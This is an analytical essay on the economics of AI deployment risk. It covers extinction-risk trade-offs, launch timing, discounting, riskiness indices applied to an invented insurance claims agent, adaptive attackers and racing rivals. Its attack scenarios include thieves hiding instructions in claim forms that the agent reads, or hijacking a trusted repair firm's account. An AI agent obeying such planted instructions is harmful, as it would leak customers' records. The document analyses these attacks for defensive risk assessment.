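Curvature explains much of the gap between the two columns, but the second is also stricter because of where its scale of wellbeing starts. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that humanity starts at about 47,000 times that level. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Replacing 430 with Jones's figure of 6, and changing nothing else, raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

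Jones's figure is better supported because it comes from standard estimates of what people will give up to reduce their own risk of dying. But the survival of humanity may be worth more than the sum of individual lives. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. One reason, according to Growiec and Prettner, is that after an individual death, other people can still have children and carry on.

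Even at a curvature of 1, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But the calculation gives the value of removing all of the risk, and nobody knows how much of it a given amount of safety research would remove.

### Longer lives for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) focuses on longer life, the benefit that matters most in Jones's tables. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people already die each day and a superintelligent AI might cure disease and ageing.

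In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, their death rate falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everybody with probability x raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent is a break-even point for average lifespan, and near it almost every such gamble would kill everyone. Someone who values the next ten years of life more than ten years in the distant future would set a lower limit.

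Developers can also delay a launch for safety research. Each year of delay gives the average person about a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch, so delay is worthwhile only while the launch risk is falling fast enough to make up for that. The best waiting times below assume Bostrom's lifespans, no discounting and an invented starting risk of 50 percent.

| Rate at which the launch risk falls | Best waiting time | Risk at launch |
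|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | None | 50% |
| 10% a year | 9.5 years | 19% |
| 50% a year | 4.8 years | 5% |

The wait is longest at the middle rate of research, because slow research yields too little to be worth waiting for and fast research is mostly done early. Bostrom finds the same pattern across his models.

He expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study, and to slow down after the easier problems are solved. So in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. If safety tests are informative, it is better to launch after repeated passes and wait after failures than to fix a launch date in advance. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

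These results depend on the assumption that only people alive today count. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom says he wouldn't defend this as the correct view, only as part of a more plausible one. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, older than most people alive, and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

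### Discounting and future people

A discount rate can reflect the chance that a benefit never arrives, the lower value of extra consumption to richer people, and a preference for having things sooner. The net-value formula already includes the first of these through λ, so a company that also raises ρ because its agent may not last will count the same hazard twice.

A patient planner prefers the cautious deployment in the invented example, but patience can also make a gamble more acceptable. At a curvature of 1 and growth of 30 percent, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a 34 percent chance of immediate extinction at a discount rate of 5 percent, and 88 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent. The risk is immediate and the rewards of growth come later, so a more patient planner gives those rewards more weight. When extinction is certain but delayed, the more patient planner instead requires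 a longer delay, of at least 267 years rather than 30.

Similarly, in Bostrom's model, a higher discount rate delays the launch if success brings only longer lives, because most of the extra years are centuries away. If success also makes life much better straight away, a high enough discount rate brings the launch forward, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement.

The choice of discount rate matters little for a five-year contract. Raising it from 1 to 5 percent reduces the weight of the final year by less than a fifth, and the company's uncertainty about its hazard is usually far greater. Over centuries, the rate can determine whether the benefits outweigh the hazard. At 3 percent, one death today counts as much as about 20 deaths a century from now, or about 400 in two centuries.

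Opponents of discounting find this indefensible because a person's suffering is no less bad when it happens later. On this view, anyone who risks extinction also risks the lives of all later generations, who have no say.

Defenders of discounting can point to Jones's model of infinite consumption with no reduction in mortality, in which the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate does. Without discounting, present people would have to refuse any risk for the sake of an endless future, even if refusing left them poor. Most voters and governments don't behave as though they owed the distant future that much.

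Bostrom excludes future people because of a separate argument about whom a decision can harm. A patient who dies waiting for a cure has lost something, but it is much less clear that someone who is never born has. If this argument is right, the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths of the people then alive, which many people find impossible to accept.

Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution. When Jones lowers the discount rate and lets AI halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, even at γ = 3. This is because future generations would live longer too, and if births continued at the same rate, there would be many more people. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Both results count additional people as a benefit, so someone who cares only about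 how well people live would not accept them.

### Adopting AI before the harms are known

The models so far assume that society knows the hazard. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that may or may not turn out to have disastrous uses. Every year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely in future. If one happens, some of the sectors using the technology will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology when

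yearly gain > current hazard × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

In an invented example, a sector gains 10 a year from adopting a technology, has a 50 percent chance of being stuck after a disaster, and loses 1,000 if it is stuck. It should wait to adopt until the chance of a disaster falls below 2 percent a year. If there is a 50 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year, the chance of a disaster starts at 5 percent a year and takes about 14 years to fall to 2 percent. If the chance of being stuck were below 20 percent, the sector could adopt immediately.

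Sectors where a disaster would do less damage should therefore adopt first, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up. They also find that adoption can need to be slower when the technology grows faster. In their model the damage from misuse is proportional to the technology's productivity, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. If the damage didn't grow with productivity, only the second reason for delay would remain.

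The case for waiting also depends on how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) considers what happens if people discover harms mainly through use. Regulators then learn little by waiting, and faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if users can easily reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal's summary of his paper, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it or are extremely worried about them.

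Each assumption is plausible for some harms. The insurance company can run tests on dummy files to learn about hidden instructions in claim forms, but it may need real customers to discover that the agent misreads certain kinds of claim. It could delay the agent's access to customer records until the tests are finished and start a small trial on claims that staff can reopen.

A regulator may not know which kind of learning applies. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), whose result Gan summarises, show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers. This recommendation depends on judging policies by their worst case. A regulator confident about how learning works could choose a policy with a better average result.

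### Who benefits and who bears the harm

The net-value formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives the gains or bears the losses. Suppose the fast and cautious deployments are claims agents, the company receives all the benefits, and its customers bear the whole loss of 100. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the company values the fast agent at 143 and the cautious one at 127, so it chooses the fast one. With the customers' loss included, the fast agent's value is 114 and the cautious one's is 118.

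Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem across the economy. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly, and they may start in the wrong sectors, because the most harmful use can also be profitable. In the 14-year example, a firm that bore less than 40 percent of the loss would adopt at once. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If regulators can't tailor the tax, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk falls may still help.

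Making firms liable for harm has a drawback if they can't tell what they will have to pay for. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability.

A deployment with a higher total value can still leave some people worse off. If the harm is repairable, the company gains 3 more a year from the fast agent than from the cautious one, while customers lose an extra 1.5. The company could compensate them and still be better off, but the formula doesn't require it to.

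People also differ in how much risk they should want to take. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to the average American, 2.5 to someone with half the average consumption, and 13 to someone with twice the average. At an extinction hazard of 2 percent a year and growth of 10 percent, the poorest of the three would want to run the AI and the other two would refuse. If the hazard were 1 percent, only the richest of the three would refuse. This assumes that everybody's consumption grows at the same rate. If the owners of AI companies collected most of the growth, poorer people would face the same chance of extinction for much less reward.

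Bostrom expects old, sick and poor people to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore brings his recommended date forward. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the choice for everyone, which worries them because they think these people are unusually willing to take risks.

Combining everything into one value hides these conflicts, so reporting risk and benefits separately can be better. Gan does this for the plan that puts safety research first. At the lowest research productivity at which the plan can guarantee both its risk ceiling and its deadline, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers lose all of the service value they would have received in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value over five years. At Gan's fitted productivity, the smallest loss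 to customers under a plan of this kind is 4.1 percent over five years. Given these figures, a customer with a two-year contract and a member of the public who never uses the service could reasonably want different plans.

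## Riskiness indices for repeated gains and losses

Net value is an average, so a company can pick the deployment with the highest net value and still run out of money. Even if every leak of customer records is repairable, a run of leaks can use up the insurance company's reserve and end the deployment. Economists have developed riskiness indices to rank risks of this kind. A riskiness index is a single number calculated from the distribution of one period's gains and losses.

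Suppose the company is choosing between a narrow agent, which handles only simple claims, and a broad one, which handles more. The figures for these agents are invented, and one unit is £10,000.

| | Narrow agent | Broad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in a month without a leak | 1 | 1.5 |
| Loss in a month with a leak | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of a leak in a month | 1% | 2% |
| Average gain per month | 0.79 | 1.07 |

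The broad agent earns 0.28 more a month on average but leaks twice as often. In this literature, each agent is a gamble, meaning a random amount of money with a positive average and some chance of a loss. The company can also turn both down.

### Stochastic dominance between gambles

Some pairs of gambles are easy to rank. One gamble first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every amount x, it is at least as likely to bring in x or more, and for some x it is more likely. Raising a gain or shrinking a loss has this effect. Second-order dominance also counts a reduction in uncertainty, such as replacing a coin toss between 0 and 2 with a certain 1. As Hart (2011), in *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, explains, one gamble second-order dominates another exactly when every risk-averse decision-maker prefers it. (A risk-averse decision-maker never prefers a gamble to receiving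 its average for certain.)

Neither of the two claims agents dominates the other. A company that hardly minds risk will prefer the broad agent for its higher average, but a very cautious one will prefer the narrow agent because it is less likely to lose 20. In most pairs of gambles, neither dominates, so stochastic dominance is only a partial order.

An index ranks every pair of gambles by giving each gamble a number. Its ranking should at least agree with stochastic dominance wherever dominance applies, but some popular measures fail this test. Aumann and Serrano (2006), in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, give the example of two even-chance gambles, one that loses 2 or gains 4 and one that loses 1 or gains 17. The second has a smaller loss and a larger gain, yet its variance divided by its mean is about 10, compared with 9 for the first, so that measure ranks it as riskier.

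Banks often use value at risk, which at the 95 percent level is the largest loss left after ignoring the worst losses, up to a total probability of 5 percent. Each of the two claims agents leaks in fewer than 5 percent of months, so its monthly value at risk is zero.

### The Aumann–Serrano index

Aumann and Serrano define the riskiness of a gamble g as the positive number R that solves

E[e^(−g/R)] = 1,

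where E means the average over all outcomes. For the narrow agent this is

0.99 × e^(−1/R) + 0.01 × e^(20/R) = 1.

The numerical solution is R ≈ 7.8. At that value, a gain of 1 has a weight of 0.88 and a loss of 20 has a weight of 12.9. These weights add up to 1 when each is multiplied by its probability. The broad agent's index is about 9.5, so it is riskier.

Every gamble has exactly one such R. With α = 1/R, the average is 1 at α = 0. As α rises, the average first falls below 1 because the gamble's mean is positive. The exponential weight on the losses then raises it again, and because the curve is convex, it crosses 1 only once more.

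Aumann and Serrano derive the equation from two requirements. First, if a more risk-averse person accepts the riskier of two gambles, a less risk-averse person must accept the less risky one. (Here, one person is more risk-averse than another only if the second accepts every gamble that the first would accept, regardless of how much wealth either has.) Second, doubling every gain and loss must double the riskiness. Only R and its multiples meet both requirements.

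R is an amount of money. A decision-maker whose willingness to gamble doesn't depend on wealth has a fixed risk tolerance, which is roughly the largest sum X for which they would take an even chance of winning X or losing half of X. They accept a gamble if its R is below this tolerance and reject it if R is above.

| Company's risk tolerance | Agents it would accept | Agent it would choose |
|---|---|---|
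| Below 7.8 | Neither | Neither |
| 7.8 to 9.5 | Narrow only | Narrow |
| 9.5 to 14.2 | Either | Narrow |
| Above 14.2 | Either | Broad |

In the last row, a company should choose the riskier agent. Aumann and Serrano stress that riskiness is not the opposite of desirability, because their index is the same for everybody while the best choice depends on who is choosing.

### The chance of exhausting a reserve

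The same number tells the company how much money to set aside. Schreiber (2012), in *Economic Indices of Absolute and Relative Riskiness*, credits Isaac Meilijson with pointing out that 1/R was already known in insurance mathematics as the adjustment coefficient, which insurers use to study the risk of bankruptcy. If a company starts with a reserve of w and repeats the gamble indefinitely, the chance that it ever exhausts the reserve is at most

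e^(−w/R).

The bound can be proved with a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied each month by e^(−g/R), where g is that month's gain or loss. For the narrow agent, a good month multiplies the score by 0.88 and a leak multiplies it by 12.9. The equation for R makes the average multiplier exactly 1, so if the months are independent, the expected score stays at 1 however long the agent runs. This is still true if the score is frozen when the reserve runs out. At that point, losses have exceeded gains by at least w, so the frozen score is at least e^(w/R). Because the score is never negative, the chance of ruin multiplied by e^(w/R) can't exceed the expected score of 1. The chance of ruin is therefore at most e^(−w/R).

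With a reserve of 40, the bound is 0.6 percent for the narrow agent and 1.5 percent for the broad one. The exact chances are about 0.26 and 0.75 percent, so the bounds are roughly twice as high but rank the agents in the right order.

Rearranging the formula gives the reserve that guarantees a chosen level of safety. To keep the chance of ruin below one in a thousand, the company needs R × ln(1,000), which is 54 for the narrow agent and 66 for the broad one. The broad agent therefore ties up an extra 12 and earns an extra 0.28 a month, a return of about 28 percent a year on the additional money, which many companies would accept.

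A deployment can have a low risk of ruin and still have a high cumulative hazard. Over five years, the narrow agent has a 45 percent chance of at least one leak, and the broad agent has a 70 percent chance. The bound on the probability of ruin can be far lower because gains in good months offset losses from leaks. That makes sense for the company's money, but the customers whose records leak don't share in those gains.

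### Repeated months and multiple copies

A ranking by cumulative hazard can reverse when the horizon changes. The Aumann–Serrano index avoids this if the months are independent and identical. Let g₁ to gₙ be the results of n months. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

E[e^(−(g₁ + … + gₙ)/R)] = E[e^(−g₁/R)] × … × E[e^(−gₙ/R)] = 1 × … × 1 = 1.

The R that solves the equation for one month therefore also solves it for the total over n months. The equation has only one solution for each gamble, so the index is the same in both cases. The narrow agent's index is 7.8 whether the company considers one month or sixty.

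For the same reason, two copies of the narrow agent with independent leaks have the same index as one copy. If the copies share a flaw and always leak together, every gain and loss doubles, and so does the index, to 15.7. With a reserve of 40, the bound on the chance of ruin rises from 0.6 to 7.8 percent. (For two different agents with independent results, Aumann and Serrano show that the combined index lies between the separate ones.)

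The index also ignores how often the gamble takes place. If the company runs the narrow agent only in months when a coin lands heads, the agent's index is still 7.8. Aumann and Serrano defend this by pointing out that anybody who would accept the gamble would also accept a 50% chance of having to take it. The chance of eventual ruin is the same, but ruin takes about twice as long to arrive. That difference could matter a great deal to a company with a one-year contract, and neither R nor the bound reflects it.

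### The Foster–Hart reserve

Foster and Hart (2009), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, look for the level of wealth below which it becomes risky to accept a gamble. Their measure, also an amount of money, is the R that solves

E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0.

The logarithm is there because gains and losses multiply the reserve when stakes grow and shrink with it. Suppose the company always uses the narrow agent on a scale that risks half of its current reserve. Each month then multiplies the reserve by 1.025 or by 0.5. The logarithm of the reserve is a sum of monthly terms, so in the long run the reserve grows if the average term is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Here the average is 0.0175, so the reserve grows by about 1.8 percent a month.

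Suppose the company uses the agent on the largest scale it can, with a reserve of 20.1 for every possible loss of 20. The average term is then about −0.005. The agent still has a positive expected gain every month, but the reserve shrinks towards zero because the rare leaks wipe out nearly all of it and the good months can't rebuild it fast enough. The dividing line between a shrinking and a growing reserve is 20.2 for the narrow agent and 20.7 for the broad agent, so the broad agent is again riskier.

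A company that faces a series of different gambles can avoid bankruptcy by refusing each one whenever its wealth is below that gamble's Foster–Hart value. Bankruptcy here means wealth falling towards zero, so a company that follows the rule can still lose almost all its money. If it adopts the narrow agent with a reserve of 20.2 and has a leak in the first month, it is left with about 0.2, or £2,000, which doesn't count as bankruptcy but is too little to keep running the agent.

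Unlike the Aumann–Serrano index, the Foster–Hart value changes when periods are combined. It always exceeds the largest possible loss, since the logarithm has no value if a loss takes everything. Over two months the narrow agent could lose 40, so its value for two months is above 40, although it was only 20.2 for one. In fact it is above 40 by an amount too small to matter, and so is the broad agent's, which means the measure hardly distinguishes between them. For a year it is at least 240, even though the chance of twelve leaks in a row is one in a trillion trillion. Hellmann and Riedel (2015) found in general that for many gambles with a large number of possible outcomes, the Foster–Hart value is close to the maximum loss. (For many common continuous distributions, the equation has no solution at all.)

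This behaviour makes some sense, because a company that decides month by month can drop the agent after the first leak, while one committed to a full year can't. But comparing Foster–Hart values is fair only if they cover the same period, which should be the time between one chance to withdraw and the next.

Schreiber offers an index for proportional stakes that doesn't have this problem. If a month multiplies the reserve by r, the relative riskiness S solves E[r^(−1/S)] = 1, which is the Aumann–Serrano equation applied to log r. S therefore doesn't change when the company combines independent months, and the argument about scores also applies to it. If the company always risks half its reserve, the chance that the reserve ever falls to a quarter of its starting level is at most (1/4)^(1/S), or 1.5 percent for the narrow agent and 4 percent for the broad one. Schreiber notes that absolute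 and relative riskiness can rank the same two investments differently. The absolute index suits a company that keeps its agent at a fixed size, and the relative index suits one that expands its agent as profits grow.

### Two complete orders

Foster and Hart's equation has little in common with Aumann and Serrano's, but Hart shows that both measures can be derived from stochastic dominance in similar ways. He starts with the option to reject a gamble. If someone would reject two gambles, it hardly matters which they dislike less. He therefore says that one gamble "acceptance dominates" another if every risk-averse decision-maker who rejects the first also rejects the second.

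The narrow agent acceptance dominates the broad one. To prove this, suppose a coin toss decides each month whether the broad agent runs. The broad agent then leaks in 1 percent of months, exactly like the narrow agent. In the other 99 percent it brings in either 1.5 or nothing, averaging 0.74, and any risk-averse company would prefer the narrow agent's certain 1. A company that rejects the narrow agent must therefore also reject the coin-toss version of the broad agent. The coin toss doesn't change whether the broad agent is better than no agent, so the company must reject the broad agent itself too.

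That ranks more pairs of gambles than stochastic dominance does, but not all. Hart compares an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10 with a two-thirds chance of gaining 50 and a one-third chance of losing 20. One risk-averse person with a wealth of 21 accepts the first and rejects the second, while another, with different preferences and a wealth of 39, does the opposite.

To rank the remaining pairs, Hart counts only rejections that hold across the board, which he does in two ways:

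- Under wealth-uniform dominance, anybody who would reject the first gamble at every level of wealth would also reject the second at every level.
- Under utility-uniform dominance, any level of wealth at which everybody would reject the first gamble is also one at which everybody would reject the second.

Both orders are complete, meaning they rank every pair of gambles. The wealth-uniform order is the same as the ranking by the Aumann–Serrano index, and the utility-uniform order is the same as that by the Foster–Hart measure.

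The second result holds because Hart considers only people who gamble more readily as they get richer, become no more willing to risk a given share of their wealth, and, for any gamble, have some level of wealth at which they would refuse it. The least cautious of these people values money by its logarithm. So they all reject a gamble at a given level of wealth exactly when this person does, which is when that wealth is no higher than the gamble's Foster–Hart value.

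The completeness depends on which people are included. A person who values money by its square root is risk-averse by the usual definition, but would accept an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 1 at any wealth that could cover the loss. Hart excludes such people as too willing to take risks. If he included them, utility-uniform dominance would rank gambles only by their largest possible loss.

Since both orders extend acceptance dominance, both measures must rank the broad agent as riskier. They can rank other pairs differently. Suppose a third agent can open only half of the records, so it loses 10 instead of 20 when it leaks, but it leaks in 5 percent of months. It gains 1 in each month without a leak.

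| | Narrow agent | Half-access agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain per month | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Aumann–Serrano index | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Foster–Hart value | 20.2 | 13.4 |
| Exact chance of ever exhausting a reserve of 15 | 8% | 14% |

The half-access agent is riskier by the Aumann–Serrano index but safer by the Foster–Hart measure. The last row supports the Aumann–Serrano ranking for a company that runs one agent at a fixed size and doesn't stop. Such a company is more likely to be ruined by the half-access agent's frequent smaller losses, even though a single leak from the narrow agent at any time in the first few months would exhaust a reserve of 15. The Foster–Hart measure suits a company that can withdraw at any time and wants to be certain of surviving the next month. With a reserve of 15, it can be certain of that only if it runs the half-access agent.

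### Short periods and sudden losses

The disagreements disappear for investments whose value moves continuously, without sudden jumps, when they are compared over a short enough period. *Comparing Local Risks by Acceptance and Rejection* (Schreiber, 2012) shows that acceptance dominance then ranks every pair of these investments, and that the Aumann–Serrano and Foster–Hart measures both approach variance / (2 × mean).

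Heller and Schreiber (2020), in *Short-Term Investments and Indices of Risk*, extend this to other decisions. They find that all risk-averse investors agree on the ranking within each kind of decision, but that the ranking depends on the decision:

| Decision about a short-term investment | Measure that ranks the investments |
|---|---|
| How much to invest | Variance / mean |
| What the opportunity to invest is worth | Standard deviation / mean |
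| How much of the average return to give up for certainty | Standard deviation |

None of this holds if the value can jump. Heller and Schreiber consider an investment whose value changes only at random moments, by an amount drawn from a gamble. Over a very short period there will almost certainly be at most one jump, so the decision to invest depends on the gamble that determines its size. Two people who disagree about the gamble will disagree about the investment, however short the period.

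A leak of customer records is a jump, since the company loses 20 or nothing whether it does its accounts monthly or hourly. Using the formula for continuous movements would seriously understate the narrow agent's riskiness, giving 2.8 instead of 7.8. With a reserve of 40, the bound on the chance of ruin would then be one in two million, while the true chance is about one in 400.

### What the company must know

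The papers behind these indices deal with gambles and financial investments, and the applications Heller and Schreiber list are to investment strategies. To use the indices for an AI agent, a company needs to know the probability of every outcome. The possible loss must also be limited, and the payoffs must be independent from month to month and not change over time. An AI deployment can easily break every one of these conditions.

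The most obvious difficulty is estimating the probabilities. If the narrow agent leaks in 2 percent of months instead of 1, its index rises from 7.8 to 13.1, which makes it riskier than the broad agent. The bound for a reserve of 40 rises from 0.6 to 4.7 percent. Above a leak rate of about 4.8 percent, the agent's average gain is negative, so it has no index, and a company that kept running it would eventually exhaust any reserve. Forecasts of rare failures can be wrong by much more than a factor of five, so an index quoted to one decimal place should come with the range of leak rates it is based on.

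Dependence between months can do even more damage, because the index doesn't reflect it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the narrow agent is sound, with a leak rate of 0.5 percent a month, and a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw, with a rate of 5.5 percent. Its average leak rate is still 1 percent, so its results for a single month have the same distribution as before and the same index of 7.8. But if the agent has the flaw, it loses money on average and ruin is eventually certain. The chance of ruin is therefore above 10 percent whatever the size of the reserve, unless the company notices that leaks are too frequent and stops using the agent.

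The gains have to stay the same as well as the losses. If competition halves the narrow agent's monthly gain to 0.5, its index rises to 12.7, even though the agent is no more likely to leak. A company that watches only the hazard rate would miss this change.

Like the net-value formula, the equations work only if every outcome is in the same unit, here money. Aumann and Serrano acknowledge that many real gambles, such as getting married or deciding on an operation, don't fit this framework easily or at all. If the company includes the harm to its customers, every index above will change with the price the company puts on that harm.

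## When rivals, attackers or the system itself respond

The riskiness indices, like every other measure so far, need a probability for every outcome. We have treated these probabilities as facts about the deployment, but a thief who wants customer records will find out what kind of agent the insurance company uses before deciding how to get in. The hazard then depends on the thief's choice as well as the company's, so a ranking can fail even if every figure in it was accurate when measured.

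### Attackers who change their route

Suppose thieves can hide instructions in a claim form, or take over the account of a repair firm that the agent trusts. The company is choosing between two agents, with invented success rates per attempt:

| | Uneven agent | Even agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 1% | 8% |
| Repair firm's account | 20% | 8% |
| Average if 90% of attempts use hidden instructions | 2.9% | 8% |
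| Average if every attempt uses the easier route | 20% | 8% |

In the past, nine in ten theft attempts used hidden instructions, and the rest went through the repair firm. The uneven agent fails against 1 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second, so its average failure rate on that record is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 percent. It looks nearly three times as safe as the even agent, which fails against 8 percent of both kinds. Once thieves learn that the repair firm works better and all switch to it, the uneven agent's failure rate rises to 20 percent, two and a half times that of the even agent. The two agents are equally safe when about 37 percent of attempts go through the repair firm.

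Thieves may take years to switch to the repair firm's account, and meanwhile the company's records will make the wrong agent look better. Suppose thieves make two serious attempts a year, and the share that uses the repair firm's account rises from 10 percent in the first year to 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent in the next four.

| Chance of at least one breach after | Uneven agent | Even agent |
|---|---|---|
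| 1 year | 6% | 15% |
| 3 years | 34% | 39% |
| 4 years | 52% | 49% |
| 5 years | 68% | 57% |

Assuming a fixed mix of attacks can also misdirect spending on defenses. Under that assumption, blocking hidden instructions completely would lower the uneven agent's score by 0.9 points, almost as much as the 1 point from halving the success rate of the other route. If thieves choose the easier route, blocking hidden instructions would not lower the score at all, while halving the other route's success rate would lower it by 10 points.

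### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about this problem for years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security had to divide money among a huge number of possible targets. Several methods for setting priorities multiplied threat (the probability of an attack) by vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the harm if it does).

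Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula ignores correlations between its terms and can't show how best to spend a budget. For example, a warehouse might be unguarded on half of all nights, and thieves might visit on half of all nights. If they visit at random, they find it unguarded on 25 percent of nights, but if they watch the guard and come only when he is away, they find it unguarded on 50 percent. Threat and vulnerability are one-half in both cases, so the formula gives the same risk.

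Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended probabilistic risk assessment, the step-by-step method from the nuclear industry. They argued that any probability depends on what the analyst knows, and that attacks are no different in this respect from natural disasters or engineering failures.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) use small hypothetical cases to show how an attacker's response to a ranking can affect its accuracy. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the list avoids the top two because they are probably well defended and the bottom two because they are probably too hard, then carries out the third. The ranking is wrong because the attacker saw it. In another case, the attacker has no idea what will work and copies the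 top of the list. The ranking is then correct only because the attacker followed it, and a list in random order would have been just as accurate.

Keeping the list secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who will strike one of two targets. An attack on the easier target has a 60 percent chance of success, and an attack on the harder one has a 30 percent chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both targets lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. Their numbers give these expected deaths:

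| Defence | Attacker learns nothing useful | Attacker learns whether the easier attack would work | Attacker learns whether each attack would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier target only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Harder target only | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Both, lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Under a conventional analysis, the defender expects an attack on the easier target and spends the whole budget protecting it. This is the best defence only if the attacker can't learn anything useful. An attacker who discovers that attacking the easier target would fail will try the harder one, which is unprotected.

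Attackers who can research both attacks are the least likely to try one, because they won't if they find that neither would work. Brown and Cox therefore say that the defender's risk is lowest in this case, but by their own figures the chance of a successful attack is 72 percent, compared with 60 percent if the attacker learns nothing.

In another of their cases, the historical record is misleading. The defender knows only the totals in the last row of this table, while the attackers know that some of them are better trained than others.

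| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group of attackers succeeds about twice as often with type B as with type A. The defender's totals are accurate, but they make type A look four times as likely to succeed, mainly because the elite members chose it more often. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Based on the totals, the defender strengthens its defences against type A. If all of the attackers switch to type B and each group keeps its success rate with that type, the overall share of successful attacks rises from 29 to 49 percent.

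Brown and Cox (2011) quote and answer a letter of objection from Ezell and Collins in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Their main points were that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work at full scale, and that a military system for forecasting crises has high standards of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision.

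Brown and Cox reply that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. They also cite an evaluation of the forecasting system, which found that a naive model could come close to those standards by relying largely on past events. Such a model misses the start and end of every conflict.

The counterexamples show that the formula can reverse a ranking, but they can't show how often this happens with real targets. The objection about scale is also partly right, because modeling the attacker's decision requires knowing the attacker's aims, options and information, which are hard to observe too.

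Other specialists share the main criticism. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) argues that terrorists and hostile states differ from natural and engineering hazards because they can observe a defender's weaknesses. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, Parnell says that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) says the analyst can choose to model a terrorist's decision either as something the defender is uncertain about or as a decision the attacker makes. The paper applies both approaches to the same examples of screening shipping containers for radioactive material.

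### A rival that keeps racing

Rivals can change a ranking without meaning any harm. Some AI companies' safety policies let them relax a safeguard if a competitor lacks it, so one company's deployment can make another's more hazardous.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* studies rivalry between two countries. It uses the same hazard equation as Gan's work on pauses and adds a follower that starts six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by picking up the leader's methods, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G, and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

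ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. The follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it takes longer than six months to make up a six-month lead. Gan sets the catch-up time at 12 months, following the AI Futures Project, and this implies that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

A monthly ceiling on hazard cuts the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, so it looks worthwhile if we consider only the leader's risk. The table shows how the global risk changes if the follower keeps racing.

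| Leader's policy | Global risk if the race ends at the first arrival | Part of that risk from the follower | Global risk if both countries run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Tightest compute floor | 67% | 64 points | 67% |

("Arrival" means reaching AI that outperforms top human experts. A compute floor fixes how the leader divides its computing power throughout development. The tightest one gives 0.85 percent to capability research, the smallest share that keeps the leader ahead, 25 percent to safety and the rest to customers.)

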